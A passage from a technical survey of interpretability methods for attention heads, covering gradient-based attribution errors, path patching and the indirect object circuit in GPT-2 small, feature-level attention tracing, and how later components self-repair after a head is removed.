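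Errors can be largest for the heads that matter most. On factual prompts with Pythia-410M, the plain gradient had a median relative error of 4.1% across all heads, but 68.7% on the top five. The two figures use different denominators, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect object task, but the plain gradient underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th. Even so, the plain gradient found 95% of the 20 most important heads, so it can be good enough for a shortlist.

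Zhang and Wang also treat a large second-order term, relative to the first-order estimate, as a sign that the estimate may be wrong. For head 4.11, the ratio of the two was 1.32. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

Zhang and Wang tested AtP* only in a smaller comparison, on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M. Their reimplementation of it reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. GIM, a method that modifies the gradient of the softmax, reduced it to 2.6%. But GIM was significantly worse than the plain gradient on 12 of the 13 tasks where they measured its error on the top five heads, so a method can improve the scores of typical heads and still do badly on the most important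 ones.

### Edges on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended attribution patching to edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. They found that it recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares scores for edges.

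The benchmark keeps a method's highest-scoring edges, replaces everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's logit difference survives. It repeats this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The score is the area between the resulting curve and full recovery, so 0 is best. On the indirect object task, the results were:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
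|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Edges, exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Edges, plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Edges, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Nodes, plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Averaging gradients between inputs did best on average across all the tasks, which also included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. But with Llama, the plain gradient did better on the colour questions (0.09 against 0.14) and the harder science questions (0.18 against 0.22).

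The benchmark counts a node, such as a whole head, as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of nodes can't be as small as one made of selected edges. The poor benchmark results for nodes therefore don't show that head scores are inaccurate. A method can also do well on edges without accurately estimating each edge's effect. In Qwen, exact patching gave a much worse circuit than the plain gradient. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they could only run exact patching on fewer examples, and because removing edges one at a time doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

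*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition on the same benchmark. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score heads and MLP matrices without a contrasting prompt, by looking for directions that the weight gradients share across paraphrases. They report results similar to or better than those of edge attribution methods on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. But weight gradients estimate how changing the weights would affect the loss, not the effect of replacing a head's output.

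### Checking the shortlist

Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradient estimates to choose which components to patch exactly. Exact patching corrects scores that were too high, but it can't find important components that the estimate scored too low to be chosen. To look for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. The bound applies to the intact model, and a backup head may have little effect there but a larger one once another head is removed. For pruning, *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes the scores after each removal, because removing one head changes the gradients of the rest.

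## Tracing the routes from a head to the prediction

Replacing a head's output measures its total effect, but doesn't show how that effect reaches the logits. A head in layer 8 might promote "Mary" directly, or it might change where a head in layer 9 attends. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. It changes what one chosen component receives from a head and leaves the head's other routes unchanged.

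### How path patching works

Path patching needs two inputs, a sending head and a receiver. Wang and colleagues pair each indirect object sentence with one that has the same template but three random names. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the residual stream after the last layer. To measure how head 8.6 affects the query of head 9.9, for example, they run the model four times:

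1. Run it on the random-name sentence and save the output of head 8.6.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, with head 8.6's output from run 1 and every other head held at its output from run 2. MLP layers and normalisation recompute. Save the query that head 9.9 would now produce.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more, replacing only head 9.9's query with the saved one. Everything after that recomputes.

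The route's effect is the change in logit difference from run 2 to run 4, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs. Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks any route from 8.6 to 9.9 that passes through a third head. In run 4, head 8.6 has its original output again, so no change passes along its other routes.

Researchers usually work backwards. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes first patching the route from each head to the logits and picking the heads with the largest effects, then looking for earlier heads that affect those, and so on.

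### Which routes count as direct

When the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures a head's direct effect on the logits. This effect is broader than DLA because path patching recomputes the MLP layers after the head, which can pass on or transform the change. It also lets the final scale adjust, and it compares the head's output with its output on another sentence instead of with zero.

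Suppose that a head's output adds 1.0 to the logit difference through the residual stream, and that its output on the random-name sentence would add 0.2. A later MLP layer responds to the head by adding 0.5 on the original sentence but 0.1 after the swap, and a later head adds 0.3 before the swap and nothing after it. If the scale stays fixed, four reasonable measures of this one head give four answers:

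| Measure | Routes included | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | Residual stream only | 1.0 |
| Swapping the output after the last layer | Residual stream only | 0.8 |
| Path patching to the logits | Residual stream and MLP layers | 1.2 |
| Ordinary activation patching | All | 1.5 |

The gap can be much wider for a head whose output becomes useful only after an MLP layer has transformed it.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, use the definition in the second row. They study heads that increment items in a sequence, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday". For one such head in Pythia-1.4B, they replaced its output with an average and sorted the passages where this raised the model's loss by what the head seemed to be doing there. Incrementing accounted for 38.2% of the loss increase when they measured the direct effect, 27% for the total effect and only 6.5% for the indirect effect.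 Someone who measured only the indirect effect would have little reason to call it a successor head. (The main text of the paper describes the procedure that its appendix calls the indirect effect, apparently by mistake.)

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find what they call a circuit, a set of components that together do most of the task. They published it in 2022, and it covers one task in one small model. It contains 26 attention heads. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they play these roles:

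| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 (previous token) | "went" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 (duplicate token) | Second "John" | First "John" | Values or keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 (induction) | Second "John" | "went" | Values or keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (S-inhibition) | "to" | Second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
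| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (name movers) | "to" | "Mary" | Logits, raising "Mary" |
| 10.7, 11.10 (negative name movers) | "to" | "Mary" | Logits, lowering "Mary" |

The other eight are backup heads, which take over if the name movers stop working.

**Heads that write the name.** Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct route to the logits at "to" and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so the first three heads normally raise the difference and the other two lower it.

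The name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Across 500 sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the further its output pointed along that name's unembedding direction, with a correlation above 0.81. Attention is a good guide to what these heads write because they copy almost any name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it gave a name all its attention. For all three heads, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

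The negative name movers also attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of what these heads would write, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that steer the name movers towards "Mary" and away from "John". They patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four heads with a large effect, which they call S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). These heads attend from "to" to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Patching all four into the queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

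All four S-inhibition heads act at the final position, so measuring only that position would not exclude them. But their output affects the prediction through the attention calculation of later heads, and doesn't need to point towards "Mary". Both DLA and path patching straight to the logits can therefore miss them.

Their output carries two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal identifies where it first appeared. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the dominant part of the output as "don't attend to the name in first position", or in second position, depending on where "John" came. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different. The model's logit difference became:

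| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A simple sum fits all six results fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

In the formula, an original signal counts as 1, an inverted signal as −1, and a random token signal as 0. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, so adding a constant of about 0.3 would remove most of the error.

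It is less clear what the position signal encodes. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes that the signal depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". The signal doesn't seem to encode absolute position, because patching from sentences with a longer opening, which moved every name by the same amount, left the logit difference at 3.57.

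**Heads that detect the repetition.** The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from heads earlier in the text. Wang and colleagues traced it to two kinds of head at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" directly, while induction heads locate it indirectly. A previous token head at "went" first records that the word before it was "John". An induction head at the second "John" then matches this record and attends to "went". In other contexts, induction heads use the same match to predict that "went" will come next again, but in this task their output gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John".

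Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with ones that carried an altered position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore seem to supply only the position signal. The token signal may come from the second "John" itself, since the S-inhibition heads attend to that position.

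Wang and colleagues didn't examine the weights to check how these heads compute and write the position. They also left the MLP layers intact throughout. Replacing the first MLP layer's output with its average reverses the sign of the logit difference, and doing the same to all the other MLP layers together brings the difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads move information when the MLP layers work normally.

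### Testing the circuit

One of Wang and colleagues' three tests of the circuit measured its faithfulness. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on random-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out heads that the model uses. For example, if either of two groups of heads could do the task alone, a circuit containing only one group would still be faithful. To test for completeness, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then check that the two still perform alike. Wang and colleagues found that they did when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that left a gap in logit difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original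 logit difference. One such set consisted of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. These sets mix heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain what the circuit was missing.

The minimality test checks whether each of the 26 heads is needed. A head passes if removing it, after removing some chosen set of others, noticeably changes the circuit's logit difference in either direction. Every head passed, though some changed it by only about 1% of the model's original value. With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 even though 9.6 is a name mover, possibly because other heads compensated.

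Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one half the size, which leaves out the negative heads, the backup heads and some of the weaker early heads. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. The naive circuit did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but both circuits did about equally badly when they searched for damaging sets to remove. A researcher who tested only faithfulness would have chosen the naive circuit and missed the heads that push against the right answer.

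### How much the 87% depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that small changes to the faithfulness test can greatly alter the score. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but their test replaces whole head outputs. Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections, keeping the positions the circuit specifies. The median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they used outputs from single random-name sentences instead of averages, and also when they replaced outputs at every position.

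The scores also varied between sentences. They were higher when "John" came first in the opening clause than when "Mary" did, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen because calculating the score involves dividing by the model's own logit difference on each sentence, and that difference is sometimes close to zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which avoids the problem but lets overshoots on some sentences offset shortfalls on others.

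Miller and colleagues argue that no single replacement method is right, because the choice partly defines the task. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages, the circuit only has to pick the right name, but if they are set to zero, it also needs the heads that indicate that a name comes next.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a case where the test itself gives the circuit the answer. Like Wang and colleagues, they added sentences that mention "Mary" again, but they ran the isolated circuit on them as well as the full model. With two such sentences, "Mary" appears more often than "John", so a model that discards repeated names might even choose "John". Both the model and the circuit still favoured "Mary":

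| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does so well because the test averages out the routes that detect a repeated "Mary". Wang and colleagues' original sentences repeat only "John", so the circuit includes the routes that detect repetition at the second "John" but none that detect it at a later "Mary". As a result, the S-inhibition heads can only suppress "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

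Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. These circuits reused every component of the original and added connections from the extra words, so the overlap in connections with the original was 92% when a sentence mentioned "Mary" twice and 85% when it mentioned her three times. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well. The overlap supports this conclusion for the choice of heads, but the original circuit's high scores do not, because they result from the test itself.

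### Testing a whole set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method from one route to any set of routes. A researcher lists the routes that should matter, gives those the original text, and gives all the others a different text. If the list is right, the output shouldn't change. To make this possible, they rewrite the network so that each route has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum, the result is

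f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In an ordinary run all four inputs are the same. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, the researcher changes only x₃. The number of copies grows exponentially with depth, so writing out every route is impractical for large models.

They tested this method on the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In that account, the first layer has a previous token head and the second has induction heads, as in the indirect object circuit. The score is 100% if the listed routes reproduce the model's loss on every token, and 0% if they do no better than feeding unrelated text to the induction heads. The simplest version scored 28.2%. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the current word, which the induction heads might also use. Adding routes for this, while limiting what the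 previous token head could read, raised the score to 48.6%.

This test is stricter than the one that gave 87% for the indirect object circuit. It uses ordinary web text instead of templates, and it measures the error on each token before averaging, so overshoots and shortfalls can't cancel. The two-step explanation is right about which heads are involved, but the low scores show that it leaves out about half of how they work on real text.

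### Explaining a head's attention

Even a perfect direct score doesn't explain a head's attention weights. It can show that a head promotes "Mary" because it attended to "Mary", but not why it attended there. Path patching can trace the cause to earlier heads, as it did for the S-inhibition heads, but each task requires a suitable pair of sentences and a new set of experiments.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a more general method that they developed at Anthropic. They train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active directions called features. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as names of aunts and uncles. Ignoring normalisation, a head's query and key are each a sum of contributions from features, so the attention score is a sum over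 pairs of features, which *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out as

score = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j (q_i · k_j) / √d + bias terms

z_i is the strength of feature i at the position that is attending, z_j the strength of feature j at the position it might attend to, and q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors that these features produce. d is the length of those vectors. Kamath and colleagues also keep terms for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

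They then calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one position and a feature in the next layer at another. Head h's share, which they call its head loading, is

a_h · z_s z_t · (f_t · W_O W_V f_s)

where a_h is the head's attention weight between the two positions, z_s and z_t are the strengths of the source and target features, and f_s and f_t are their directions. This has the same form as a source token's contribution to a DLA score, with a feature in place of a word's unembedding direction. If z_s and z_t are both 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.5 and a projection of 4 carries 2 units of a connection. Another with a weight of 0.9 and a projection of 0.1 carries 0.09. The first head therefore carries about 96% of the connection, although it attends less.

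Connections between features more than one layer apart are much harder to trace, because information can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a chain can use one head or none at each layer, which gives 2,197 possible chains over three layers and about 138 billion over ten. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, so that each connection passes through at most one head. However, connections through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and a description of them may hold only for the prompt being studied.

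### Interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that token. With the new method, they found a small set of heads that carried the connection. These heads' attention scores came partly from a general tendency to attend to names and partly from a specific match with names of aunts and uncles.

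To test this, they reduced the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where these heads used it to calculate attention. After this change, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the feature drives the attention, since the heads could still copy whatever they attended to.

The experiment required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

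Kamath and colleagues also gave the model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered "B". The heads that carry this answer attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened this feature on option B, and in some tests also added it to A or C. They report that the results support their account. They could only partly explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because the autoencoder's errors hid the connections from other positions.

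In another case, the per-head shares were needed to explain the model's answers. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features at "banana" that contributed to the answer were fairly similar in the two cases and didn't explain the difference, but different heads carried them. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads switched the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

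### What the feature pairs leave out

A list of feature pairs explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Suppose one pair adds 5 to the score at every position. That pair has no effect on the weights, even if it is the largest term in the list, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms at other positions too, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. They also left the role of position in the "Aunt Sally" example for later work. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so some of what determines a score isn't in the residual stream.

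Other researchers avoid the autoencoders and their reconstruction errors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features in the query and key vectors without training anything. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key weight matrices into simpler pieces, so that an attention score becomes a sum over pairs of these pieces.

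*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that directly accounts for the competition between positions. ACC++ splits each earlier component's output along the directions that a head's queries and keys are most sensitive to. It ranks these signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this backwards from the heads that affect the logits gives a circuit for a single prompt from a single run, with no contrasting sentence. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, these circuits had 154 connections on average, compared with 639 for an earlier version that ignored the softmax.

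Removing a signal is guaranteed to affect where a head attends but not the answer, though Franco and colleagues found that it often affected the answer too. They also had a language model describe the signals, and counted a signal as interpretable if its description fit the text that activates it better than it fit random text. By this fairly lenient test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

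Their circuits for the indirect object task fall into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depend heavily on which name comes first, and heads receive different signals in each group. In Pythia-160M, smaller changes in wording matter more. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by averaging over both name orders and 15 templates, so it may combine several mechanisms that use many of the same heads.

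## Later components that compensate for or erase a head's output

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Something after the head has made up the other 0.3. This is self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda define as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In this case that is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The direct effect is the head's DLA score, with the final scale frozen. Removing a head means replacing its output with its output from an unrelated text. The replacement usually has a direct effect near zero, so the change in direct effect is roughly the negative of the original score.

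A negative result can mean two things. If a head lowers the logit by 0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and later components have again offset most of the change. But if a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.9, the result is −0.4, because later components depended on the head's output and contributed 0.4 less without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The formula gives only the net effect, so if removing a head causes 0.3 of repair and 0.3 of breakage, the result is zero, the same as if later components had not responded.

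### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while studying the indirect object task. When they removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads started copying the right name, and the negative name movers suppressed it less. They called the replacement heads "backup name movers".

A year later, McGrath and colleagues found something similar with whole layers. When they removed one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and that removing a layer usually affects only a few of the layers after it.

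Dropout may explain part of these effects, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with redundant parts. It can't be the whole explanation, since McGrath and colleagues saw the same effects in models trained without dropout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, replaced each head's output in turn, and compared the head's average direct effect with the average change in the correct token's logit. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. They found the same pattern in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mainly in the later layers. For these comparisons, they used only the 2% of tokens on which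 each head had its largest direct effects, because most heads contribute little to most tokens.

Repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still did some damage. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M has large direct effects on some tokens, but its direct effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda suggested that later components may repair this head almost fully. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

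### How normalisation repairs a logit

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair. Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head, and only the final normalisation can produce this repair.

The earlier formula for a change of scale, (S/S′ − 1) · z + (S/S′) · Δ, shows how much this can restore. Take a logit z of 15, a head whose removal takes away a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02:

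0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so normalisation restores 0.29. If the ratio were above about 1.034, removing this helpful head would raise the logit.

Normalisation restores much less when the measure is a logit difference. If the starting value is 3.56, the average difference in the indirect object task, instead of 15, the same removal lowers the difference by 0.44, so normalisation restores only 0.06.

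The ratio S/S′ also depends on how the head's output is removed. Rushing and Nanda measured it for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, 98.75% when they used the head's average output, and 100% when they used zero.

They estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. This figure is rough. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100%, because on some tokens the repair is many times the direct effect and would make a plain average meaningless. As they point out, an average of 30% could then mean that normalisation repairs everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different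 quantity. If a head contributes 1.0 but removing it lowers the output by only 0.5, the total repair is 0.5. If normalisation provides 0.3 of that, it repairs 30% of the direct effect but accounts for 60% of the repair.

### Suppression that stops

A later component can also compensate for a head's removal by subtracting less from the logit. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If we remove the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

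After the output of head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was replaced, neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for some of the change. On many tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet the most helpful one compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

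The neurons that compensate for a head differ from one prompt to the next. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. About 40% of the neurons in the final layer also seem to change slightly, some in each direction, and their changes largely cancel. The contributions of the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair, so their sum overstates their share of it.

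Attention heads that suppress copying, called negative heads, also compensate for removed heads. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers in the indirect object task and measured how much each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total change because they had less to suppress. They also compensate for each other, so removing 10.7 tends to make 11.10 suppress the name more.

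Backup heads account for much of the rest. When the name movers write "Mary", the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less to it. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more.

It is less clear what normally keeps the backup heads inactive. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that points along the unembedding direction of "Mary", but only from the input that later heads use to decide where to attend. Most backup heads hardly reacted, so the signal that controls them must be mostly in the rest of the name movers' output, which DLA for "Mary" doesn't measure.

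### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair into parts that add up almost exactly:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and the harm is the fall in the logit difference. Release is how much less the copy-suppression heads suppress the answer. Backup is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in the indirect object task led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from backup, 0.32 from release and 0.14 from normalisation.

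They then compared six Pythia models after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, more than made up for the loss, and its logit difference ended up 0.05 higher than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, the logit difference fell by about 0.38. Part of the reason is that the larger model had less suppression to remove. In the intact models, copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest and 0.2 in the largest.

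Gupta and colleagues also prevented repair by holding later heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. In this experiment, they removed heads worth about 0.8 logits. The results for three of the six models were:

| Pythia model | Deficit | Harm | Harm with backup heads held | Harm with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
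| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net response of the remaining attention heads was only 0.07 logits, but holding the backup heads fixed increased the harm by 0.30. This suggests that backup heads still help in large models but that other changes offset much of their effect. Gupta and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, that opposing responses cancel. The removal may also disrupt later components that use the removed heads' output, and their backup term includes any such loss. If later layers depend more on these heads in larger models, the net response would shrink even if the backup heads compensated as much as they do in smaller ones.

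In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the harm from freezing heads reached twice the deficit, so freezing does more than undo repair. A frozen head also affects the components after it, which the experiment did not freeze.

If the trend holds, removing a head from a large model would reveal more of the head's direct effect than removing one from GPT-2 small. But the evidence comes mainly from one task and one family of models, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

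### Why models repair themselves

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the guess at the next token held in the residual stream. Under this hypothesis, several heads may be able to copy a name, and the earliest one to detect that a name is needed copies it and signals that this has been done. If we remove that head, a name is still needed, so a later head copies it.

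Some of their evidence fits this hypothesis. Backup name movers copy names on ordinary text even when no heads have been removed, so they do more than replace missing heads. They also start copying in the indirect object task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda fed the output of head 21.1 back into its own input and found that it wrote less in the direction of the answer, as if the answer had already been written. However, later components don't seem to compensate when previous token heads or induction heads are removed, so the hypothesis may apply only to some kinds of work.

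Much of the repair may be a side effect of the experiment, since replacing heads' outputs can put the model in states that no text would produce. The repair from normalisation is a clear example, because it results from division.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the components that appear to compensate respond in the same steady way whether or not anyone removes anything. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They varied these neurons' activations on a scale λ, which is 1 at the value for the actual statement, −1 at the value for its partner and 0 halfway between. A later component's contribution to the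 verdict was roughly a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

If γ is negative, the component contributes more to the verdict as the original signal weakens. Of the 81 later components tested, mostly chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. A component that stayed inactive until the signal disappeared and then switched on would not give a straight line.

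The scale also shows how arbitrary zeroing can be. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. For the true statement, setting the activation to 0 corresponds to λ = −2, well past the value for the false statement. For the false statement, it corresponds to λ = 2, which strengthens the original signal. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes the verdicts on the two statements in opposite directions relative to the correct answer, and neither result shows what happens when the neuron's signal is absent.

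A component can follow a straight line whether or not it opposed the verdict in the intact model. If own is 1 and γ is −1, for example, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 at the midpoint, as a dormant backup would. Ahmad and colleagues did find components that opposed the verdict in the intact model. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

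They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because removing a head usually shortens the final vector, while swapping one activation for another may not. The result is also measured as a difference between logits, which rescaling affects less.

### Finding a dormant backup

Self-repair makes the effects of removing heads non-additive, because the damage from removing two heads together can differ from the sum of the separate effects. Take a later component that passes on the larger of two inputs, 2 from head A and 1 from head B, and ignores head C, which also writes 1:

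| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
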